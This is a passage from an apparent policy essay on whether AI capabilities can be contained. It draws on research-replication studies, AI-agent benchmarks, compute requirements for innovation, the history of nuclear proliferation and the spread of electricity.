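Results from larger models were harder to reproduce. *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied DeepSeek's published algorithm to a model with 32 billion parameters. Their model scored 30 points on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. DeepSeek's paper had evidently left out important details. Yu's team found its own fixes by experiment, reached 50 points in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and published the code and data. Anyone with enough chips could then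 run the improved method, whereas a laser builder who solved the electrode problem could help only those who visited or telephoned.

None of these projects reproduced R1, which scored about 80 on the same competition. They also began with models that other companies had trained at much greater expense. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning stage at about $294,000, on top of nearly $6 million for the base model, and the larger figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Another Berkeley project, DeepScaleR, spent about $4,500 to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 43, but much of that model's ability came from distillation, because DeepSeek had already trained it on R1's answers.

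Some of what TinyZero and *DAPO* appeared to recreate may already have been in their starting models, which came from Alibaba's Qwen family. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen model's answers at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

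### AI agents as replicators

Nearly all these efforts relied on people with rare skills. If AI agents could supply the skill, a published method would be useful to many more people. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference, working from scratch and without looking at the original code. The OpenAI team worked with the people who wrote the papers to divide the job into 8,316 separate requirements, and an AI model graded the attempts.

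The best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from quitting early. Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three attempts at each. On three of those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

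The human score matters more for the question of containment. The participants were trained, had the full paper and could use AI assistants. They also had notes in which the original researchers cleared up ambiguities, much as the Canadians did for the laser builders by telephone. Yet after two days, the best of three attempts was still far from reproducing the paper, meeting less than half of the weighted requirements. The participants would surely have done better with more time and with more than the single modest chip that most of them had.

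The agents were better at writing code than at getting results from it. On a version of the test that graded only the code, o1 scored 43.4%. In a longer run on the full task, o1 made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower task. It drew on a public contest to train a small language model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. For each of 19 records, an agent received the previous record-holder's program and had to match the next improvement, either without hints or with hints that ranged from an outline of the code to a short paper. The score is the share of the human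 speed-up that the agent recovered. For example, an agent that cut a run from ten minutes to nine would score 50% if people had cut it to eight. Even with detailed hints, the agents struggled to match the human improvements.

The agents in both benchmarks ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are limited evidence, and answering an open question is harder than copying a known method. But if agents can already do the engineering, a small group's lack of engineers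 will be less of a safeguard than it used to be.

### Cheap to invent, expensive to use

A group with all the skill it needs may still not have enough chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how much computing it takes to invent a better training method. Scher, from the same institute, relied on this study for the claim that half of recent innovations needed no more than eight H100s. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, traced each to the paper that introduced it, and added up the computing used in the experiments reported there. The inventors of the Transformer, the 2017 design on which modern language models are based, used a single machine with eight chips, all much weaker than an H100. A quarter of the innovations required almost no computing because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

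Barnett concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware for this research. His count leaves out failed experiments, many of the later, larger trials, and closed companies' secret discoveries, but he points out that researchers short of chips would use them more carefully. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has been roughly doubling every year. If that continues, it will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. China could easily obtain that much, but most private groups could not.

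Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important innovations helped people with few chips much less than people with many. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they took a small modern model, swapped its improvements for older methods one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Even with allowances for better data and other things they did not test, the total gain at this scale stayed under a factor of 100.

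They found most of the missing gain by comparing the Transformer with the older design it replaced, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating both trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing model size against training data contributed another factor of 3.7, again mostly at large scale, and the remaining improvements brought the total to about 3,360. Developers with big budgets therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than developers with small ones.

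Barnett's and Gundlach's findings are compatible. The Transformer took very little computing power to invent but became most valuable to companies with enormous numbers of chips. China may have enough hardware to discover new methods but still gain less from them than the United States.

These figures also affect the lag formula, which depends on how quickly the compute needed to match a leader's model falls. Leader and follower have both had the Transformer since 2017, so its advantage over the LSTM no longer helps anyone catch up. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, everything else they counted had cut the compute needed about tenfold by 2023. Spread over six years, that is less than 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 25-fold shortage of chips would take more than eight years to overcome. The older estimate of a 22,000-fold saving implies about 2.5-fold a year and a lag of three and a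 half years.

Eight years is almost certainly too long, because the tenfold figure leaves out better data and stops before reasoning models arrived. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that those models were worth another tenfold increase in compute. The direction of their finding is more certain than its size. The factor of 352 comes from extending a trend far beyond the largest model they trained, which had 29 million parameters, and they say that better tuning might have improved the LSTM.

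The advantage of large training runs may also reflect the choices of past developers more than any law of nature. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to scale because they were scaling up. Developers who expected to stay short of chips might have looked for different methods. The GPT-2 contest gives this idea some support, because volunteers working with a tiny model on one machine made its training more than 15 times faster in under a year. However, part of that gain came from fitting the program closely to one type of chip and would not carry over to other machines.

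### From a small copy to a frontier system

A successful reproduction shows that an idea works outside the laboratory where it began, with the resources available to the group that reproduced it. Sometimes the idea also works at a larger scale. Muon, a training technique that came out of the GPT-2 contest, later helped with much larger models. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method can look unimpressive or even do harm in a small experiment and still help in a large one. A group with few chips has trouble telling which of the thousands of published ideas are like this.

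The leaders can solve this problem for their followers by publishing what they used. Barnett could compile his list only because Meta and DeepSeek had described in detail how they built their models. Anyone else can read the same documents and skip the ideas that those companies left out. In this respect, a detailed account of one large, successful model may help a follower more than many papers reporting small experiments.

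Other knowledge is hard to acquire without a lot of hardware. One innovation on Barnett's list, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips, took almost no computation to develop but needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s to test. Frontier developers now train on many thousands of chips and need more to serve their users. None of the AI experiments described here included training or serving a model at that scale, just as the Livermore physicists never had to produce nuclear material. A proper test would give a capable team the published literature and a cluster as large as a frontier developer's, but it is unclear who would pay for it.

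## The historical record of nuclear weapons

Government efforts to build nuclear weapons are a rough test of whether published science and money are enough to produce a dangerous technology. These governments had access to published physics and often had plenty of money, but they had to produce a working bomb, not just a design. Most of the basic science has been public since 1945, and the tools have become much easier to get, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Some people cite this as proof that governments can contain a dangerous technology, while others say that AI is too different for the example to help. Both claims depend on why so few states have nuclear weapons.

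### Secrets or materials

The Americans who first planned for atomic energy did not expect to keep it secret. In 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson sought advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, warned that the American monopoly "will inevitably disappear". The monopoly consisted partly of knowledge, and scientists could pass on the theoretical part of that knowledge in words.

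The board therefore concentrated on uranium ore and the plants that turn it into bomb material, which, unlike knowledge, could not be passed on in words. It doubted that inspectors alone could police rival nations that each ran such plants. The Acheson-Lilienthal report instead proposed to give an international authority sole charge of the dangerous activities and to leave most research free. Inspectors would not have to guess the purpose of a national enrichment plant, because any such plant would break the rules. The United States would have had to share its knowledge with the authority and so lose its lead sooner. Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. One explanation is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43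 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

Congress relied on secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and the production of material for them secret from the moment anyone created it, without an official having to classify it. This applied even to information that private citizens worked out for themselves. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule survives in later law. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain did in 1952.

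In 1979 the Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing a writer's conjectures about how hydrogen bombs work. As MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, the case failed, drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

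### Forecasts and results

If knowledge had been the main obstacle, the number of nuclear powers should have grown quickly as that knowledge spread. Many people expected this. In March 1963, when there were four, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were at most seven, including Israel, which has never openly tested a bomb, and India, which had set off one device that it described as peaceful. Pakistan and North Korea came later. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

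Later entrants also tended to take longer. MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

| Country | Start of development | First test, or first weapon if untested | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 (untested) | 11 |
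| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 (untested) | 8 |

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted seventeen "dedicated" projects, meaning those in which the highest political leaders had clearly committed to producing a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, which agrees with the first seven rows of the table. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, in about seventeen years on average. If the spread of knowledge had set the pace, the later projects should have been faster.

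### Skill that documents do not carry

One possible explanation is that the published knowledge was never enough. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore and studied the history of several national programmes. They argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper summary of their research, that making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, which dies with the people who have it unless they train successors. The world could therefore "uninvent" the bomb, in the sense that a country that wanted it back would have to repeat much of the original learning, even with the textbooks. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) applies the idea to the whole network of materials, skills and institutions behind a nuclear arsenal.

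Even the best physicists underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

The Soviet programme was close to a test of whether a bomb can be copied from documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet designers decided to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. Britain also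 took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

But not all of this time went on acquiring skill. The Soviet Union had to build an entire plutonium industry in a country ruined by war. MacKenzie also mentions that every country that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s, when he wrote, seems to have succeeded at the first attempt, which counts against the theory. (Most experts regard North Korea's first test, in 2006, as at least a partial failure.) The early failures he describes came at Livermore, whose first two tests, in 1953, fizzled. Livermore had access to the Los Alamos records but had chosen not to copy that laboratory, so its failures are poor evidence of how hard copying is.

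There is also reason to discount the designers' testimony somewhat. They said that a newcomer took five years to become useful, and that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One had tried and failed to put what he knew into a classified textbook. But many designers were then resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and their case was stronger if nothing could replace judgment gained from testing. They also worked on compact, highly refined weapons, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. A lack of skill can therefore explain why some programmes took years longer than others, but it can hardly explain why most countries have no bomb.

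### Centrifuges and the Khan network

Bomb material is a more obvious obstacle. By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project. More than four-fifths of it went to the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% to Los Alamos.

Export controls on nuclear technology rest on the idea that other countries cannot develop it without help. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this stopped being true decades ago. His evidence is the history of about twenty national programmes to develop the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. A basic centrifuge still requires only the manufacturing tools that were state of the art in the 1960s, and ordinary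 industry has since moved far beyond them. Kemp concludes that nearly all states can now make such machines without foreign help or goods that export controls could stop. He adds that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect.

The record broadly supports him. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. American officials had early warnings of this. *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*, a National Security Archive collection, includes a contractor's report that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small plant, though it would need help to do so quickly. The National Security Archive has also documented that American occupation authorities in West Germany refused to let Brazil buy centrifuges there in 1954. By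 the late 1980s Brazil was enriching uranium in its own centrifuges, though it has never built a bomb.

Iraq fits Kemp's argument less well. *Preventing Illegal Exports* describes how the leaders of Iraq's centrifuge programme decided in the late 1980s that they could not make the parts of a modern Western machine accurately enough, and set out to buy them abroad. Other governments in a hurry may also choose a harder design than they need, as Kemp could say Iraq did, and export controls can then slow them down. Kemp's sample also includes industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence of what a poor country could do. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), points out that Kemp does not deny that the controls have some merit.

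The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for the European enrichment consortium URENCO in the 1970s. Pakistan used the designs, along with parts bought from European companies, to develop its own bomb. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Libya bought drawings of a weapon and a complete kit for an industrial-scale plant, but made almost no progress. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Muammar Gaddafi gave up the project two months later. Inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates, according to Hymans. Khan's career is therefore evidence for both sides. He got around the controls by stealing knowledge and finding willing sellers, but his customers depended on bulky goods that governments could intercept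 and on engineers who could make them work.

### Badly run programmes

Hymans thinks Libya lacked a government that could let its engineers work without interference. In his account, the early nuclear powers succeeded largely because professional scientists controlled their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later projects were in states where a strongman could override experts and promote flatterers. Money made little difference, since the countries that succeeded were on average poorer per head at the start than those that failed.

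Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans blames the failure on a long series of distrustful and domineering interventions by Saddam Hussein's government. He argues that China's project succeeded even under Mao because its leader, General Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from politics. China tested its first bomb in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution, which badly harmed the country's unfinished nuclear submarine project.

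This explanation may reflect hindsight, since a failed project will always look badly managed. Later projects also faced the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Hymans replies that the treaty's inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. Iraq, for example, had hidden a huge programme from the inspectors. This is a fair answer about inspections, but it doesn't address the possibility that well-run countries had stopped trying.

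### What the statistics add

Political scientists have tried to separate these causes statistically. Most use data with one entry per country per year to test which conditions made a country more likely to start or complete a weapons programme. Matthew Kroenig's "Importing the Bomb" (2009) focused on sensitive assistance in the second half of the twentieth century, meaning help with weapon design, bomb material itself, or plants that could produce it. It found that countries that received such assistance were significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

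In "Spreading Temptation", published the same year, Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that even peaceful help made countries more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they faced military threats.

Both studies suggest that supply matters, but the countries that receive nuclear technology are not chosen at random. A government that asks for a plant to extract plutonium may already want a bomb, and the data cannot fully separate the effect of the plant from that existing motive. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller also questions whether civil nuclear power is as dangerous as Fuhrmann's result implies. He argues that a power programme adds to a country's technical capacity, but makes a secret weapons project easier to detect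 and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because the programme relies on foreign suppliers.

Miller's earlier article, "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014), explains why sanctions may work better than they seem to. He combined data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. The sanctions rarely stopped existing programmes. But from the late 1970s, when Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible, countries that depended on American trade or protection became less likely to start one. Those that still tried were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions had little effect on them. Miller also examined South Korea and Taiwan, two dependent allies that had started programmes earlier and gave them up under American pressure.

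His finding suggests another reason for the slowdown Hymans described. If the threat of sanctions discouraged well-run, outward-looking states, a disproportionate share of the remaining projects would have been in badly run ones. Their high failure rate would then be weaker evidence of how hard it is for a competent government to build the bomb.

Other studies measure how much states want the bomb. In a 2004 study of 154 countries from 1945 to 2000, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that countries facing external threats were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries with a great-power protector or strong ties to the world economy were less likely to.

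None of these results is very secure. There have been only seventeen dedicated projects and about ten successes since 1942, so a few disputed dates can change the results. In 2016 Mark Bell retested the proposed causes with several other statistical methods and found that most explained or predicted little.

### Knowledge, material and will

A common estimate, which Hymans thinks too high, is that more than forty states could build a bomb within a few years if they wanted to. Only seventeen have ever seriously tried. If the estimate is even roughly right, more of these states lack a bomb because they didn't want one than because they couldn't build one. MIT News asked Kemp why countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but no bomb. He said most states would rather have good relations with the United States and its partners than a weapon they don't urgently need.

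Scientists can also be unwilling to work on a bomb. Tito ordered a Yugoslav bomb, but many of the experts he had sent to the West for training stayed there, and one who came back, the physicist Ivan Supek, campaigned against nuclear weapons. Hymans takes this as an argument for scientific openness.

Among the states that did try to build nuclear weapons, obtaining fissile material accounts for most of the expense and much of the delay. It can also deter governments from trying. Plants take years to build, which gives other governments time to discover them and apply pressure, and a leader who expects a long, costly and visible effort may decide not to begin. A lack of textbook knowledge explains the least about why so few countries have the bomb. By the late 1960s, Livermore's physicists had shown that able outsiders could design one without secrets, yet few countries went on to build one.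 Controls on nuclear technology have therefore mainly delayed weapons programs, while alliances, sanctions and weak demand turned that delay into nearly permanent restraint.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no input that governments can withhold the way they withhold bomb material, and gains value gradually rather than all at once.

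The nuclear record makes the first of these differences look especially important. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the bomb is useless for almost everything except deterrence, so most governments gave up little by going without it. Few would willingly go without AI, which they want for medicine, business and administration as well as for their armed forces. If weak demand was a major reason nuclear weapons were contained, the same controls will achieve less against AI.

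AI's breadth of use also makes it harder to design a bargain like the NPT's, which lets countries that renounce the bomb have nuclear power. That bargain is workable because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that nothing similar separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

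Inspection is a further problem. Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the "dead zone" for arms control partly because inspectors would learn too much. In a later chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they observe that states could accept inspectors in nuclear power stations because the visits revealed little about conventional forces. For AI, they suggest instead that the leading states and companies form a cartel, partly modelled on the group of states that coordinates nuclear exports. Its members would put verifiable marks or distinctive hardware into military AI, and outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to buy it. This might create useful habits among the members, but a state that wanted to hide a weapon could leave out the mark.

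The point about graded value is less damaging to the case for controls. Horowitz and Kahn argue that even a single primitive bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the usefulness of AI depends on how well it performs. They slightly overstate the contrast, since the superpowers each thought it worth building tens of thousands of warheads. But if it is broadly right, delaying a rival may be worth more in AI than it was with the bomb. A rival that got its first bomb ten years late had most of what it wanted from then on, while one whose models remain a year behind is at some disadvantage for as long as the lag lasts. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea unproven.

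Horowitz and Kahn are less convincing when they contrast AI know-how, which can be copied, with nuclear raw materials, which they describe as scarce. Uranium ore is fairly common. Enriched uranium is scarce, but a country with centrifuges can make its own. If Kemp is right that almost any state can build centrifuges, bomb material is harder to withhold than Horowitz and Kahn suppose.

Advanced chips may be easier to withhold than nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the controllable input. He notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Countries also cannot stockpile chips for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive.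 Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import large numbers of the best chips only if they accepted international safeguards on AI. He concedes that it would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that critics might call it unfair, as they do the NPT. Large importers without effective AI rules of their own, such as Saudi Arabia, might also resent it. The case depends on compute continuing to drive progress in AI.

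The history of the centrifuge helps to show where chip controls would be strong and where they would be weak. Centrifuge makers had a fixed target, since a machine of 1960s design was good enough for a bomb, and ordinary industry eventually became able to build one. Chipmakers trying to match the frontier have a harder task, because the leading designs keep improving. But a group that wants only a certain dangerous capability does have a fixed target, and each year better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach it. Better design can also reduce the amount of material needed for a bomb, but not several-fold every year, because that amount depends mostly on physics.

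Chips also differ from uranium in what they produce. Each bomb needs its own material, so controls on that material limit the number of bombs. A cluster of chips can train one model after another, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them for almost nothing. Running the copies still takes chips, and serving a large model to many users takes a lot of them. Chip controls can therefore partly limit how widely a country uses a model it has stolen or downloaded, but they do much less to restrict a small group that needs to run only one copy.

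An AI model also doesn't depend on a living tradition of skill in the way that MacKenzie and Spinardi say a nuclear bomb does, since people who could never have trained a model can download and run one. The skill of training frontier models might still disappear if everyone stopped practising it, but for now the number of people who have it is growing.

The management problems that defeated Libya and Iraq may protect against some pariah states and terrorist groups, at least if they have to train their own models. They offer little protection against China, whose companies know how to run large AI projects. The NPT, as a treaty between rivals that already had the bomb, may be a more relevant precedent for China. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, argue that it became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in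 stopping the bomb from spreading further. A similar agreement on AI, such as the bargain with China that Mallaby proposes, would need both governments to see the spread of AI to others as a danger to themselves.

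## How electricity and other general-purpose technologies spread

Weak demand helped to contain the bomb, but almost every country wanted electricity. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity" in 2017, and people who doubt that AI can be contained often have a similar comparison in mind. James Lindsay, who interviewed Graylin for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that anybody had ever "won the electricity race". Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and keep improving. People get the full benefit of such a technology only when they also change the things around it, such as machines, buildings and training.

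People can use electricity without knowing how to make generators, motors and transformers, just as they can use AI without knowing how to build it. Economists have measured the spread of use much more thoroughly than the spread of know-how.

### Arrival and use across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017; final version 2018) covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and put the average at 42 years.

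Records often don't go back to a technology's first use in a country, so both studies infer the date from the way its use grew later. They take a series such as electricity generated or telephones installed and adjust it for national income. Use usually grows quickly at first and then more steadily. If two countries are otherwise alike but growth is slowing more sharply in one of them, that country probably started later. In simplified form, the curve is

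log of use = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*),

where *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. A longer lag moves the curve to the right. The term *a* moves it up or down and reflects how intensively a country uses the technology once it has it. Comin and Mestieri assumed that *b* and *c* are the same in every country. When they let *c* vary, they could not reject this assumption in 94% of cases, but they also had to discard about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

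The table below shows their results for some of the technologies. The last column compares the average country in the sample with the average Western one.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
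| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Newer technologies have spread to countries much faster, especially poorer ones. On Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach any other, while one invented in 1975 took about 11 and 15. Comin and Hobijn point out in an earlier version of the first study (2008) that this acceleration continued throughout the two centuries, so it began before the internet.

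The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. The same trend lines imply that countries outside the West used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, but one from 1975 only about 25% as intensively. In Comin and Mestieri's model, changes in lags and intensity together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the West and the rest since 1820. However, the trend in intensity explains only 11% of the variation outside the West. For example, the gap is wider for cars than for personal computers, which are newer.

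Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, followed each technology as it aged and found countries converging by about 4% a year. Comin and Mestieri instead compared older technologies with newer ones. Both findings can be true, because countries that adopt late can catch up on every technology they adopt and still face a wider gap on the next one.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer technologies and found that the gap had closed for mobile networks. They estimate that developing countries use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones, but their 4G data count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how widely networks have been built than of how much people use them.

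The length of these lags depends on which year is treated as the date of invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and get a lag of 37 years, although electric cars were already on the roads in 1900. For AI, one could likewise reasonably start counting in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, or in 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

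A country's lag behind the leader is a more relevant measure for containment. *World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, measures how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Fink and colleagues give the example of Vietnam, which in 1994 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980. Usage lags are large, often comparable to the number of years by which a country trails the United States in income.

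None of these studies measures who can make the technology. A country that imports all its turbines counts as a user of electricity, just like one that builds its own. The 47-year average therefore doesn't show how long the know-how took to spread.

### Electric motors in American factories

A technology can take decades to come into wide use after its invention, even in a country that has the know-how. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) reported that electric motors made up less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. Motors took roughly another two decades to reach half.

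In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and owners built factories with several storeys to keep everything close to the engine. At first, many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the steam engine with a large motor, which saved little energy. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor. With no shafts to work around, an owner could put the whole factory on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and concludes that lower energy use mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

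To do this, owners had to put up new buildings while the old ones still worked, train workers to control their own machines and, according to the History News Network summary of David's account, give them different contracts. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that mains power first had to become cheaper and more reliable, and that limits on immigration after the First World War raised wages, which gave owners a reason to get more from each worker. Productivity in American manufacturing then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

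The timing of the switch is well documented, but its effect on productivity is less certain. The original returns of the manufacturing census were destroyed, so economists have mostly had to work without figures for individual factories. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) rebuilt them for North Carolina from a state department's reports. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared five industrial countries and questioned whether electrification raised productivity much.

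Secrecy had little to do with the delay, since any American factory owner could buy a motor. This complicates the arguments on both sides of the containment debate. It suggests that a rival who obtains a technology may still take decades to benefit from it. It also suggests that a leader who withholds the technology for two years may gain little if both countries then need twenty years to reorganise.

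### Ding on inventors and adopters

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of great-power competition on this kind of delay. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the larger and more lasting gains come from spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, and that this depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant scientists. The more usual view is that a country rises by inventing the key technologies of its time and dominating the new industries they create.

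Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had many more mechanics who could install and adapt machinery. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and in much of science, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits this rise to the spread of American machine tools and the broad training of mechanical engineers, and thinks electricity came into wide use too late to explain it. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan fell behind instead, and Ding thinks this was because Americans used computers in more industries and trained more people to program them.

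Ding (2022), in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, explains that a company developing a general machine-learning method needs outsiders to adapt it, because the company does not have the data or specialist knowledge of every industry that could use it. Shared standards and open-source software make that adaptation easier. A government that restricts information about a general-purpose technology therefore risks slowing its adoption at home. For a maker of aircraft or chip components, by contrast, the same openness would mostly give away secrets.

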